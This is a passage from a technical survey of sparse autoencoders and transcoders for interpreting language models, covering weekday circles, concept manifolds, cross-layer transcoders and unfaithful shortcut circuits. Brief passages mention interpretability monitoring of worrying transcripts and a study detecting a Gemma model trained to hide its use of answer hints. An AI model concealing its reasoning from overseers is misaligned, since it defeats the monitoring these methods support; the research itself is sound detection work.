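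The researchers built a reference dictionary from these three variables. To get the direction for "the repeated name is John", they averaged the activations for all such sentences and subtracted the overall average. To change a variable, they removed the direction for its old value and added the direction for the new one. At least 80% of the time, the model then gave the same answer as it did with activations from a sentence that really had the new value. The three variables therefore captured much of what the model used for the task, although another description might have worked too.

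This reference is better than a list of plausible concepts because the researchers had tested it on the model. In their editing test, they searched, for each sentence, for whichever latents would bring the activation closest to the target, and counted how many they had to change. An SAE therefore did not need to have latents for the same three variables.

SAEs trained on sentences from the task could change the order of the names by altering a handful of latents, but they had only limited success in changing the name that appears once. A version with fixed random directions did much worse, so the test could detect the benefit of training the directions. SAEs trained on ordinary web text often needed changes to 32 or more latents, and they did no better than the task SAEs with random directions. That comparison favours the random version, because it was trained on sentences from the task.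 The researchers had also done little tuning, and better SAEs might do better.

The SAEs trained on web text still had many latents that matched the task's variables, such as a particular name in a particular position. Even when the labels fit the inputs well, a few latents were not always enough to control the model.

The most informative failure occurred in a part of GPT-2 that uses both names. Removing either name's direction there changed the model's preference between the two answers by about the same amount. Yet over a wide range of dictionary sizes and penalties, SAEs learned latents for many of the names that appear once but for few of the repeated names. The directions for the repeated names were slightly shorter, and when Makelov and colleagues shrank the contribution of the names that appear once, the SAEs learned more latents for the repeated names.

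In this case the model used both variables, but the SAE mostly captured the larger one. The training loss favours this because leaving out the larger variable would add more to the reconstruction error than leaving out the smaller one.

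## Tests of the assumption that features are single directions

In nearly all the artificial data in the last section, each feature had one direction, so those tests could not show what an SAE does with a feature of another shape. If a network stores a property as a curve or a surface, the SAE still returns a list of directions, and each may look sensible. Researchers have therefore searched language models for features that need more than one direction and examined how SAEs represent them.

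### Days of the week in a circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found the best-known example of a multidimensional feature. They grouped latents from SAEs trained on GPT-2 and Mistral 7B by the cosine similarity of their directions, then rebuilt activations from one group at a time and plotted the results in two dimensions. In one GPT-2 group, the days of the week formed a circle in calendar order. Other groups gave circles for the months and for the years of the twentieth century.

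Engels and colleagues agree that a circle is linear in the sense that every point on it is a sum of two directions, but they object to treating the two coordinates as separate features. They call a two-dimensional feature irreducible if no choice of axes splits it into two independent features (as latitude and longitude might be) or into features that never occur together (as breeds of dog might be). Real data fit these definitions only roughly, so Engels and colleagues scored 1,000 groups of GPT-2 latents by how nearly irreducible each was. The groups for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th.

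To test whether models use the circles, the researchers asked them questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 day questions and 125 of 144 month questions, and Llama 3 8B did about as well. GPT-2 also has the circles but got only 8 of the 49 day questions right, so a model can have a circle without being able to do the task. In the two larger models, the researchers fitted a circle to the activations at the word for the day or month. They then moved the activation to another day's place on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a question about the other day.

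The swap shows that the model uses the plane to identify the day, but not that it uses the circular order, because any arrangement of seven distinct points in a plane could produce the same result.

### How a sparse code covers a circle

If a network stores a property as a position on a circle, and the SAE's decoder offset is at the circle's centre, the SAE needs at least three latents to reconstruct every point. Three latents pointing 120° apart are enough, and four at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° also work. Two are too few because latent values cannot be negative, so latents at 0° and 90°, for example, can reconstruct only the quarter of the circle between them.

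The point at 30° is (0.87, 0.5). With four latents, the SAE can rebuild it by giving the latent at 0° a value of 0.87 and the latent at 90° a value of 0.5, a total of 1.37. With eight latents, 45° apart, it can use the latents at 0° and 45° with values of 0.37 and 0.71, a total of 1.07. With 24 latents, one points at 30° and can rebuild the point alone with a value of 1.

In general, if neighbouring latents are s degrees apart, the cheapest exact code for a point uses the two latents on either side of it. If the point is a degrees from the first, their values are sin(s − a)/sin(s) and sin(a)/sin(s). Each latent is therefore active on an arc of 2s degrees, and the sparsity penalty depends on the total of the values:

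| Latents | Arc on which each latent is active | Average total of the values |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 240° | 1.65 |
| 4 | 180° | 1.27 |
| 8 | 90° | 1.05 |
| 24 | 30° | 1.01 |

The dictionary in every row reconstructs the circle perfectly. Larger dictionaries give narrower arcs because these lower the penalty, although the network's circle is the same throughout. The reductions in the penalty shrink quickly, from 0.38 for the fourth latent to 0.04 for the last sixteen combined.

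A real encoder cannot always compute these ideal values. But *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) reports the same pattern in ReLU SAEs trained on points from a circle. With 4, 8 and 24 latents, each latent fired on its own arc, which the paper calls tiling, and the loss kept falling slightly until there were dozens of latents.

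An SAE could tile a curved feature with many latents, leaving too few for other features. Michaud and colleagues assume that the loss on a curved feature with n latents is proportional to n^(−β), and that the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^(−(1+α)). If β is smaller than α, adding latents to a common curved feature can lower the loss more than learning a rare feature would. They simulated a case in which only the most common feature was curved, and an SAE with 100 million latents found just 3 million features.

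Nobody knows α or β for a real network, but one result suggests that the problem may be mild. When Michaud and colleagues let the distance from the centre vary between 0.5 and 2, the SAEs did not tile the shape and the loss soon stopped falling. The GPT-2 circles also vary in this way, since Engels and colleagues found that the strongest direction of variation in these groups was a kind of intensity, which changes the radius and makes the shape more like a cone.

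### Concept manifolds in Llama

In mathematics, a manifold is a smooth curve or surface, but researchers use the word loosely for any curved, low-dimensional arrangement of activations. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways an SAE can represent a manifold. In capture, a small fixed group of latents is active everywhere on the manifold and works like a set of coordinates. In shattering, each latent covers its own patch of the manifold, and different patches share almost no latents. Dilution is a mixture of the two, in which many latents with overlapping patches are active together and no small group can represent the manifold alone.

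The first test used TopK SAEs with 512 latents on artificial data. The data contained 48 known manifolds, including circles, spheres, doughnut shapes, spirals and straight segments, with a few added together to make each 128-dimensional activation. The SAEs captured the manifolds best when about four latents could be active at once. They shattered the manifolds when fewer could be active and diluted them when more could. The same SAE design can therefore represent one shape in three different ways, depending on how many active latents the researcher allows.

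Bhalla and colleagues then trained five kinds of SAE, including ReLU, TopK and Matryoshka designs, on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and kept those that explained more than 85% of the variance. For concepts such as temperature, colour and the days of the week, they added latents one at a time, always choosing the one that most improved the reconstruction of the concept's manifold. The reconstruction kept improving well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions the manifold occupies. Some of this excess is unavoidable, since even a circle needs three non-negative latents to cover two dimensions, but the improvement continued well beyond that minimum. They classify this result as dilution.

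Individual latents responded to only part of a concept's range. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a shorter account from Goodfire, where much of the team works, gives the example of temperature. A latent labelled "Cold weather and its effects" fires at one end of the curve, and a latent for extreme heat fires at the other. Both labels may be accurate, but neither shows that the two latents belong to one scale.

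The latents for years are harder to describe as tiles, because some of them don't cover a single stretch of the timeline. Most of the SAEs learned some latents that carry information about the decade and others that fire on years with the same last digit, such as 1957, 1967 and 1977. Together, these latents seem to represent the tens and units digits separately. If so, single directions may suit the years better than the word "manifold" suggests.

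Tiling may also explain why SAEs trained with different seeds disagree, as Bhalla and colleagues point out. In the circle example, turning all four latents by 45° would leave the average loss unchanged, so two runs could learn different latents that describe the circle equally well. This holds only if the network uses the whole circle. If it uses only a few points, some positions for the latents are better than others.

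### Seven points or a ring

The days of the week seem to be such a case. Engels and colleagues found that the days sat at seven points around a circle, with nothing between them. To test whether the gaps could have a meaning, they gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". The early phrase moved the activation towards Sunday and the late one towards Tuesday, which suggested that the circle might represent continuous time.

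Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this idea, mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, in *Spokes, not a Ring*. They reproduced the shifts, but these were at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases about weather, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. They also gave the model sentences that stop just before an hour, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. A change of the same size in a direction outside the circle's plane, taken from the difference between late and early times, moved the prediction by one to two hours, which shows that Llama does store the time of day, but outside that plane.

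They also moved the layer 2 activation around the circle at a steady speed. The model's predictions hardly changed near each day and changed rapidly in between. When they did the same in layer 28, close to the output, the changes were smoother. Bhalla and colleagues had taken smooth changes in the output, such as those between Wednesday and Thursday, as a sign that manifolds affect the model's behaviour. The layer 28 result is a reason for caution, because smoothness can depend on where the researcher intervenes.

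Sentences that left the day uncertain, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", pulled the activation towards the centre of the circle but left it pointing at one of the two days, so the gaps between days were still empty. In ordinary web text, activations for the same day were widely scattered, but most of the scatter came from the preceding words, which shifted all seven days together. After Gupta and colleagues subtracted this shared shift, seven separate clusters remained.

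An SAE can represent seven separate points much more easily than a continuous circle. Seven latents, one pointing at each day, reconstruct every point exactly with activations that sum to 1, and an eighth latent would not lower that sum. In that case, "Tuesday" is a good label for a state that the model treats as distinct, and the list of latents omits only the order of the days. However, days are already discrete, and Gupta and colleagues leave open whether colours, which vary continuously, would behave the same way. They also warn that low sensitivity to small changes may not be a reliable sign of a genuine state.

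Whether the missing order matters depends on how the model calculates with days and months. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) traced this calculation in Llama 3.1 8B. When asked for the month six months after August, the model adds six and eight to get 14 and then converts 14 to February, rather than moving six steps around a circle of twelve. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the activation from a month question into an ordinary addition problem, the model gave the expected sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers such as 114 for 14 as correct. Copying in the other direction, from "6+8=" into a month question, produced February.

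Engels and colleagues had called the circles the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks. That now looks wrong, at least for Llama 3.1, although the model may still use the weekday circle to read which day the question mentions. Circles for numbers, with periods such as 5, 10 and 20, do take part in the addition. On the circle with period 10, the numbers 4 and 14 share a place. Feucht and colleagues changed the model's answers by changing its position on these circles, though they had to make the changes ten times larger than normal. They also found 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in one part of layer 18, that do much of the adding. Setting these to zero cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. The evidence still supports features with more than one dimension, although the model doesn't do the arithmetic on the weekday circle, which is the easiest to see.

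### Fragments without curved features

An SAE can also break up a feature that is a single direction. In the image study discussed earlier, Mencattini and colleagues found that a latent for an object often fired on only some of the object's patches, for example missing parts of a staircase. They attribute this to the assumption that patches are independent, and their alternative SAE keeps the linear representation hypothesis unchanged.

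To show that the assumption is false, Mencattini and colleagues predicted each patch's activation in the vision model DINOv2 from other patches in the same image. Neighbouring patches predicted it better than the same number of randomly chosen patches. Their SAE estimates the part of a patch's activation that it shares with its neighbours from those neighbours alone, and represents the rest with a second set of latents.

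With TopK, the F1 of the best latent for each kind of object rose from 57.5% to 65.4% of the F1 of a linear probe trained on labels. The codes also followed the outlines of objects more closely. On artificial data, an SAE with the same two sets of latents but no preference for agreement between neighbours did worse, so the improvement did not come only from the more elaborate encoder.

A fragmented latent by itself is therefore weak evidence of a curved feature. The linear probes could detect these objects along a single direction, and changing the SAE's independence assumption about neighbours reduced some of the fragmentation. But the best latents still performed much worse than the probes, so either that assumption is not the only cause or the new SAE corrects it only in part.

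### Reading an activation in steps

Another response is to keep the directions and change the encoder. An ordinary SAE computes all its latents in one step, which works best when the directions are nearly at right angles. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) replace this step with matching pursuit, which selects latents one at a time, each to fit what the previous ones left over.

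In a two-dimensional example, the directions for French, cooking and French cooking are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (4, 3). The projections onto the three directions are 4, 3 and 4.8, so the encoder first picks French cooking with a value of 4.8. Subtracting 4.8 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (1.12, −0.84), which French fits best, with a value of 1.12. A one-step encoder that took the two largest projections would use 4.8 and 4, double-counting the part that the two directions share.

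The second reading depends on what the first step removed, so no fixed weighted sum of the activation could produce it. Matching pursuit can therefore find features that are directions but can't be picked out by a single weighted sum. It can also make a poor first choice. In the example, the two steps leave an error of 0.84, but French at 4 and cooking at 3 would have rebuilt the activation exactly.

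Costa and colleagues compared the method with four standard SAEs on images of handwritten digits. It reconstructed the images better at every level of sparsity they tried, with half as many parameters. It tended to choose something like a whole digit first and then add pen strokes. The directions in its dictionary were more similar to one another than those in the standard SAEs' dictionaries, but the ones it used together on any one image were less similar.

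The longer companion paper, *From Flat to Hierarchical*, tested matching pursuit on an artificial hierarchy in which parents and children were at right angles but siblings overlapped. Matching pursuit preserved this structure, while standard SAEs and SAEs trained with a hierarchical objective distorted it. In models that handle both images and text, it also found shared features that the standard SAEs missed. However, its stepwise encoder favours directions at right angles to those it has just used, so it suits this kind of hierarchy by design. On the larger benchmark described earlier, its latents also matched the known features poorly.

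These SAEs relax the assumption about how a network's features can be read, but they still assume that the network stores each feature as a single direction. They rebuild an activation as a sum of these directions, so they would also need several latents to cover a circle.

### Error that larger dictionaries do not remove

If some features are not directions, they might show up in what SAEs fail to reconstruct. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tried to predict the reconstruction error with a linear function of the original activation. The function explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. In middle layers of two Gemma 2 models, the part of the error that the function could not predict stayed about the same size as dictionaries grew at fixed L0. They also recomputed the codes with a stronger encoder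 that, like matching pursuit, chooses latents in steps. This reduced the total error slightly but hardly changed the unpredicted part.

Larger dictionaries should gradually pick up missing directions, so error that they don't reduce may be a sign of something else in the activations, such as curved features. But "non-linear" describes this error, and features that are single directions can produce it too, so it is poor evidence for curved features. Suppose a feature is a single direction and its latent has a threshold of 1. When the feature's strength is 0.5, the latent stays off and the error is 0.5. When the strength is 2, the latent can reconstruct the feature and the error is zero. The error is also zero when the feature is absent, so it is not a linear function of the feature's strength.

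### Putting the latents back together

Bhalla and colleagues point out that if an SAE's reconstruction is good, its latents together must still preserve the shape of a curved feature, whatever their labels. In the circle example, anyone who knows which four latents belong together can recover the exact position from their values. An SAE can detect a circle even if no single latent represents it, but the difficulty is working out which latents to group.

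Engels and colleagues grouped latents by the similarity of their directions, but the resulting groups depend on how many latents the SAE uses to cover a shape. If 24 latents are evenly spaced around a circle, neighbours have a cosine similarity of 0.97, so the method can link each latent to the next all the way round. With only four, neighbours are at right angles and opposite latents have a similarity of −1, so the method would treat all four as unrelated.

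Bhalla and colleagues instead looked at which latents fire together. They estimated how much each latent's activity raises or lowers the chance that every other latent is active, after accounting for how often each one fires and for the influence of the rest. Latents that cover different parts of a curve tend not to fire together, which is as clear a sign that they are related as firing together would be. On three known manifolds (colours, days and temperature), this method grouped the latents correctly, while grouping them by similarity of direction did not. The test used only three latents for each manifold, and Bhalla and colleagues call the method a workaround because it is unreliable when a latent takes part in several structures. However, it also found a manifold they had not looked for, which represents how imprecise a scientific measurement is.

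Designers can also build the groups into the SAE. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) describes a method that switches on whole blocks of directions, so one block can span the plane in which a circle lies. A TopK SAE is the special case in which every block contains one direction. Researchers can therefore treat the assumption that features are one-dimensional as a setting and vary it, as they do dictionary size.

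The weekday circles came from ordinary SAEs. At one layer of Mistral 7B, Engels and colleagues compared the plane they got by grouping SAE latents with one they fitted to the activations using the correct days. They used each plane to swap one day for another. With the SAE's plane, the model's score for the new answer ended up 2.01 above its score for the old one, compared with 2.58 for the fitted plane. When they used the same planes two layers earlier, the SAE's plane still gave a margin of 2.32, but the fitted one had no effect. The SAE's plane was apparently more stable than the fitted one, although SAEs are not designed to represent two-dimensional features.

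An SAE spreads a circular feature across several latents, and a researcher who suspects that those latents belong together can check. In this respect it is less restrictive than the first design of the Fermilab detector, which would have recorded no neutral currents at all. Checking is easier when the researcher knows what pattern to look for, as with the calendar order of days, months and years. Engels and colleagues found few other features of this kind that they could interpret. They could not tell whether such features are rare, have too many dimensions to plot, or were missed by their method of grouping latents.

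## Transcoders and the same assumptions applied to computation

An SAE describes what an activation contains, but not how the network produced it. Researchers often use transcoders to study a computation, such as the month arithmetic in Llama.

Each layer of a language model has two main components. Attention moves information between tokens, and a block of neurons called the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then processes each token separately. Each component adds its output to the activation it received. An SAE trained on an MLP's output learns to reconstruct that output. A transcoder instead learns to predict the MLP's output from the MLP's input.

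### Predicting an MLP's output

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained the plain version. It has the same encoder and decoder as the basic SAE, but its loss compares the decoder's output, TC(x), with the output of the MLP:

loss = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

In a transcoder, a latent stands for a step of computation in which the MLP detects one thing in its input and writes another to its output.

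This makes it easier to trace how one latent affects another. With an SAE on each side of an MLP, the effect passes through a great many neurons and changes with the rest of the input. A researcher might find that a latent for Polish surnames switches on a later latent in one sentence without knowing whether it would do so in another. With transcoders, the direct contribution of latent i to a later latent j on the same token is

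zᵢ × (direction of i · encoder weights of j)

Only the first factor depends on the input. If latent i has the direction (0.6, 0.8) and latent j has the encoder weights (1, 0), a value of 5 for i always contributes 5 × 0.6 = 3 to j.

Dunefsky and colleagues tested the method by working out what a GPT-2 latent responds to without reading any text that activates it. They traced it back to earlier latents for semicolons, surnames, years and opening brackets, and guessed that it fires on semicolons in citations. The examples that activated it most strongly included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

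Transcoders keep the SAE's assumptions about fixed directions, sparsity, dictionary size and non-negative values. They also assume that the computation itself can be rewritten as sparse units, each of which reads one direction, applies a threshold and adds its result to the output. An SAE assumes only that the output is a sparse sum, whatever produced it. The transcoder's extra assumption may not hold, because the neurons in many current models multiply two weighted sums together, and approximating a product takes many threshold units.

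### Comparisons with SAEs

Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 latents from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE without knowing which were which, and judged 41 of the transcoder's and 38 of the SAE's interpretable. That difference is too small to favour either. At the same sparsity, transcoders preserved the model's predictions at least as well as SAEs did, though the researchers had tuned the learning rate only on transcoders.

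Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, found a larger difference. They also introduced the skip transcoder, which adds a direct linear path from input to output:

f(x) = W₂ TopK(W₁x + b₁) + W_skip x + b₂

The label scores below measure how well a latent's description predicts when it fires. The loss increase measures how much worse the network predicted text with the replacement in place. All the models in the table used 32 active latents.

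| Network | SAE label score | Skip transcoder label score | SAE loss increase | Skip transcoder loss increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 74.6% | 86.4% | 1.10% | 0.73% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 77.2% | 85.7% | 1.50% | 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 80.5% | 84.6% | 1.60% | 0.53% |

On Pythia-160M, a plain transcoder had a label score of 85.4% and a loss increase of 1.23%. The better labels therefore came mostly from the new target, and the better predictions from the linear path. That path has no latents or labels, so part of the improvement comes from computation that the skip transcoder leaves unexplained. Label scores are weak evidence about what a network has learned, because latents from random networks can also score well. The result on predictions does not always hold. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* cites a Google DeepMind study in which transcoders did worse than SAEs on MLP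 outputs at all six layers tested in Gemma 2 2B.

Transcoders also did better than SAEs in a test where the true directions were known. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small language model on children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP to fire at once. Each MLP output was therefore exactly a sparse sum of known directions. They gave an SAE and a transcoder the correct dictionary size and sparsity. The transcoder direction closest to each true direction had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 to it, compared with 0.465 for the SAE.

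The transcoder kept its advantage when the researchers changed the number of active latents or the rule for choosing them. But the network had exactly the form a transcoder assumes, so the test cannot show whether ordinary MLPs have that form. Even in these favourable conditions, the transcoder's directions fell well short of a perfect match.

### The right output from the wrong computation

A transcoder can predict an MLP's output by a method the MLP does not use, just as different sorting algorithms can put a list in the same order. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) argues that this makes transcoders riskier than SAEs. An SAE's latents may be an awkward but valid description of an activation, whereas a transcoder that uses a different method from the MLP can mislead researchers about how the network will behave on new inputs.

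Olah's example is a network that replaces each number in a list with its absolute value. It uses two neurons per number, one for positive values and one for negative values. A transcoder trained on random sparse lists learned the same solution. Olah then made one list, (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear in about 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned a latent for that list, although the network processes it the same way as any other list.

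A simple version of such a latent is ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), which writes its value to the first three outputs. On the repeated list, it correctly gives 1, 1, 1, with one active latent replacing three. If the first number falls to 0.9, the network gives 0.9, 1, 1, but the latent gives 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 because it writes the same value to all three outputs, while the network computes each one separately.

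Small changes to the input reveal the mistake, so Olah proposed training on them too. The Jacobian is the table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. Penalizing differences between the network's Jacobian and the transcoder's Jacobian removed the memorized latent but slightly distorted some of the others. Olah presented this as a preliminary result and doubted that an exact match would be desirable in real networks, where superposition blurs the Jacobian.

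### Cross-layer transcoders and replacement models

A network may strengthen the same feature over several layers, and separate transcoders then need a new latent for it in each. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, avoid this repetition with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), whose latents read from one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

a_l = JumpReLU(W_enc,l x_l)

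ŷ_l = the sum of W_dec,m→l a_m over all layers m ≤ l

loss = Σ_l ‖y_l − ŷ_l‖² + λ Σᵢ tanh(c ‖dᵢ‖ aᵢ)

Here x_l is the activation at layer l, y_l is the true MLP output, and dᵢ is the vector formed by concatenating all of latent i's output directions. The tanh function levels off at 1, so the sparsity penalty increases little when a strongly active latent becomes stronger.

Replacing every MLP's output with the transcoder's prediction gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer language model, the largest cross-layer transcoder had 10 million latents, and its replacement model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues excluded prompts that the original got wrong or found very easy. Errors compound because each layer receives the slightly wrong outputs of earlier layers.

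To study one prompt, they therefore build a local replacement model. They record the transcoder's error at every token and layer and add it back as a fixed correction. They also fix the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others, and the factors the network uses to scale its activations. The local model reproduces the original's output exactly, but only because the transcoder's errors have been added back.

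An attribution graph is a diagram of this local model. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active latents, the errors and the possible outputs, and its links show how much each node adds to another. On one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues traced 61% of the influence on the output back to the input tokens with a CLT, and 37% with separate transcoders for each layer. In both cases, the rest came from the errors.

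An error node has no incoming links, so any explanation stops there. When Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for malware written in scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had led to the refusal.

Holding attention fixed leaves out other steps. For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph attributed the answer "B" to a latent for tokens that follow "(B)". It did not show how the model had identified 1945 as correct, because that depended on which tokens the model attended to. A later update in the Transformer Circuits Thread introduced a way to decompose attention as well.

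A replacement model that needs no corrections could still work differently from the original. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that a replacement model for Qwen3-0.6B matched the original's top prediction 98.7% of the time on the study's own prompts, and concludes that poor transcoders cannot explain why the study found no circuit of a certain kind in Qwen3-0.6B. But *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that comparing outputs cannot distinguish two mechanisms that behave alike, and that an attribution graph is first of all an explanation of the replacement model.

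Interventions are a stricter test. Ameisen and colleagues switched off latents in the original model and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the effects on later latents and the graph's predictions. When they made the same changes in both the local replacement model and the original, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable for short chains of steps than for long ones.

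### A skipped step

A CLT can also reproduce every layer's output while leaving out a step. Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, demonstrated this with a two-layer network whose weights they set by hand. Its inputs a, b, c and d are each 1 or −1, and it checks whether a differs from b and c differs from d. The first layer computes four intermediate values:

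e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

The second layer combines them as i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1). For the input (1, −1, 1, −1), e and g are 1 and f and h are 0, so i = 2 − 1 = 1. If only one pair differs, the intermediate values add to 1 and i is 0.

A CLT could instead have a first-layer latent s = ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3), which equals 1 for (1, −1, 1, −1) and 0 for the other fifteen inputs. If s writes 1 to e and g in the first layer and 1 to i in the second, every output is correct for this input without a second-layer latent. Three similar latents cover the other inputs for which the answer is yes.

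The training loss favours this shortcut. A latent that writes only to e and g has an output vector of length √2, or about 1.41. Writing to i as well raises the length to √3, or about 1.73. With c = 1, this raises the tanh penalty from 0.89 to 0.94, whereas a separate second-layer latent for i would add 0.76.

When Lange and colleagues trained a CLT on this network with enough sparsity pressure, it reconstructed both layers perfectly without using any second-layer latents. Four of its latents each fired on one of the yes cases, and four others detected pairs that did not differ. Separate transcoders for each layer learned the real second step, because first-layer latents cannot contribute to a second-layer transcoder's reconstruction.

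Erasing e and g between the layers exposes the shortcut, because the network's i falls to 0 while the shortcut still gives 1. Unfamiliar inputs can also expose it. For (2, −1, 0, 0), the network computes e = 2 and i = 1, but all four shortcut latents stay at 0.

Lange and colleagues looked for signs of the same thing in language models. In GPT-2 Small, the CLT often had over three times as many active latents in its first layer as in later layers, while separate transcoders trained similarly used about the same number throughout. They also studied how Gemma-2-2B completes a standard software licence with the word "sell". Separate transcoders had latents for lists of present-tense verbs, which also fired on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 controls. The researchers found no counterpart in a CLT, whose graph suggested that the model had memorized the licence.

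### Answers to the argument

Nobody knows how Gemma completes the licence. Lange and colleagues accept that it may have memorized the text, in which case the CLT is right and the separate transcoders show an intermediate step that Gemma doesn't use. They also note that their small network has only 16 possible inputs. A shortcut that needs a latent for every combination may be impractical when there are far more inputs.

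CLTs also do not always remove intermediate steps. Ameisen and colleagues' companion study of Claude 3.5 Haiku used one and still found multi-step reasoning. A 2025 review by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from five organisations describes a similar graph for Gemma 2 2B. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated latents for Texas and then for saying "Austin". The graph also had direct paths from Dallas to Austin, which could be shortcuts in the model or in the transcoder.

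When several layers strengthen the same feature without transforming it, one latent that writes to all of them is the correct description, and a chain of separate latents exaggerates the number of steps. But Ameisen and colleagues give an example in which the correct description is unclear. In a graph made with separate transcoders, latents for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforced each other over several layers. The CLT's graph was simpler and did not show this exchange. If the exchange also happens in the original model, the CLT is unfaithful to it.

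One proposed remedy is to penalize a latent's output to each layer separately, so that writing to an additional layer adds the same penalty as using a new latent. A reader who tried this on Qwen 3 reported little change in how the active latents were distributed across layers. Lange and colleagues also suggest letting each latent write only to the next few layers, which would still allow short skips.

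*Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) fixes the total number of active latents across all layers for each token. On Qwen3-8B-Base, training put most of them in the middle layers, and the graphs accounted for more of the model's output. This reduces the worry that CLTs inevitably concentrate their active latents in the first layers. But TopK doesn't penalize the length of a latent's output, so nothing discourages an active latent from writing to extra layers, and a more complete graph may still contain shortcuts.

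### Splitting, absorption and training runs

Splitting and absorption also occur in transcoders. Paulo and colleagues found about as much absorption in transcoders as in SAEs, though their measurements were noisy. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent in their cross-layer transcoder (CLT) active on all twelve. The latents became more specific as the CLT grew. Ameisen and colleagues often group related latents by hand to get a usable graph.

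Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, report that splitting and absorption did not appear in their transcoders by default. They did find that most latents depended on the training run. They trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B with different seeds and counted the latents whose encoder weights and output directions both recurred. They also checked which of the shared latents closely matched a single neuron in the MLP:

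| Latents in the transcoder | Shared between seeds | Shared latents that match a neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,100 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 |

Increasing the dictionary from 32,000 to a million latents only about doubled the number that recurred. Most of the recurring latents matched neurons, except in the largest transcoder. Across 13 public transcoders, latents that matched neurons were a minority of the dictionary but accounted for roughly half of all latent activity in late layers.

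Shabalin and Piotrowski then compared Jacobians, as Olah had suggested. The transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 to the MLP's. The latents that matched neurons reached about 0.3 on their own, while all the others together reached only about 0.05. In one type of transcoder, many of the other latents also stayed close to their random starting directions.

This is good evidence that the neuron-matching latents describe the network, since neurons are part of it and the training loss includes no term for them. In Llama 3.1 8B, such latents matched the addition neurons that Feucht and colleagues had found. Removing their contributions cut accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%.

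The other latents are harder to judge. Some have clear meanings that single neurons lack. For 75.6% of the two-word phrases tested, the transcoder had a latent whose strongest example contained the phrase, and neurons almost never did. But Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model itself represents these phrases as units. When they started a transcoder's encoder weights at neuron directions instead of random ones, the training loss was the same, but 92% of the latents ended up at least moderately similar to a neuron, compared with 11% from the random start. Very different sets of latents can therefore reach the same loss, and the starting weights help determine which set a researcher gets.

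Their comparison covers only small changes to the input, and a latent that combines many neurons could still matter for larger ones. They also studied CLTs only briefly.

### Current practice

Researchers at the laboratories use these tools mainly to generate hypotheses. In a typical investigation described in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), researchers start from a transcript of worrying behaviour, look for important SAE latents in it, then use those latents to monitor other transcripts or build attribution graphs. Even a short transcript can produce thousands of active latents, many of them related to syntax. Anthropic's research fellows have therefore tried training SAEs on the average activation over a whole conversation turn.

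Outside the laboratories, Singhal and Kumar, in *Believe it or Not*, applied Google DeepMind's public CLTs for Gemma 3 1B to a version of the model trained to hide its use of answer hints. They used the CLTs to detect anomalies, which does not require every latent to be a real step in the model's computation. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses separate transcoders to trace circuits in Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters, and often changes a latent's value to check its interpretation.

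## Interventions and comparisons with other methods

Researchers can use latents to change what a network does, which is a good reply to the charge that latents are artefacts. Hacking valued this kind of evidence in microscopy. Another reply is that methods built on other assumptions sometimes find the same things.

### Steering Claude 3 Sonnet

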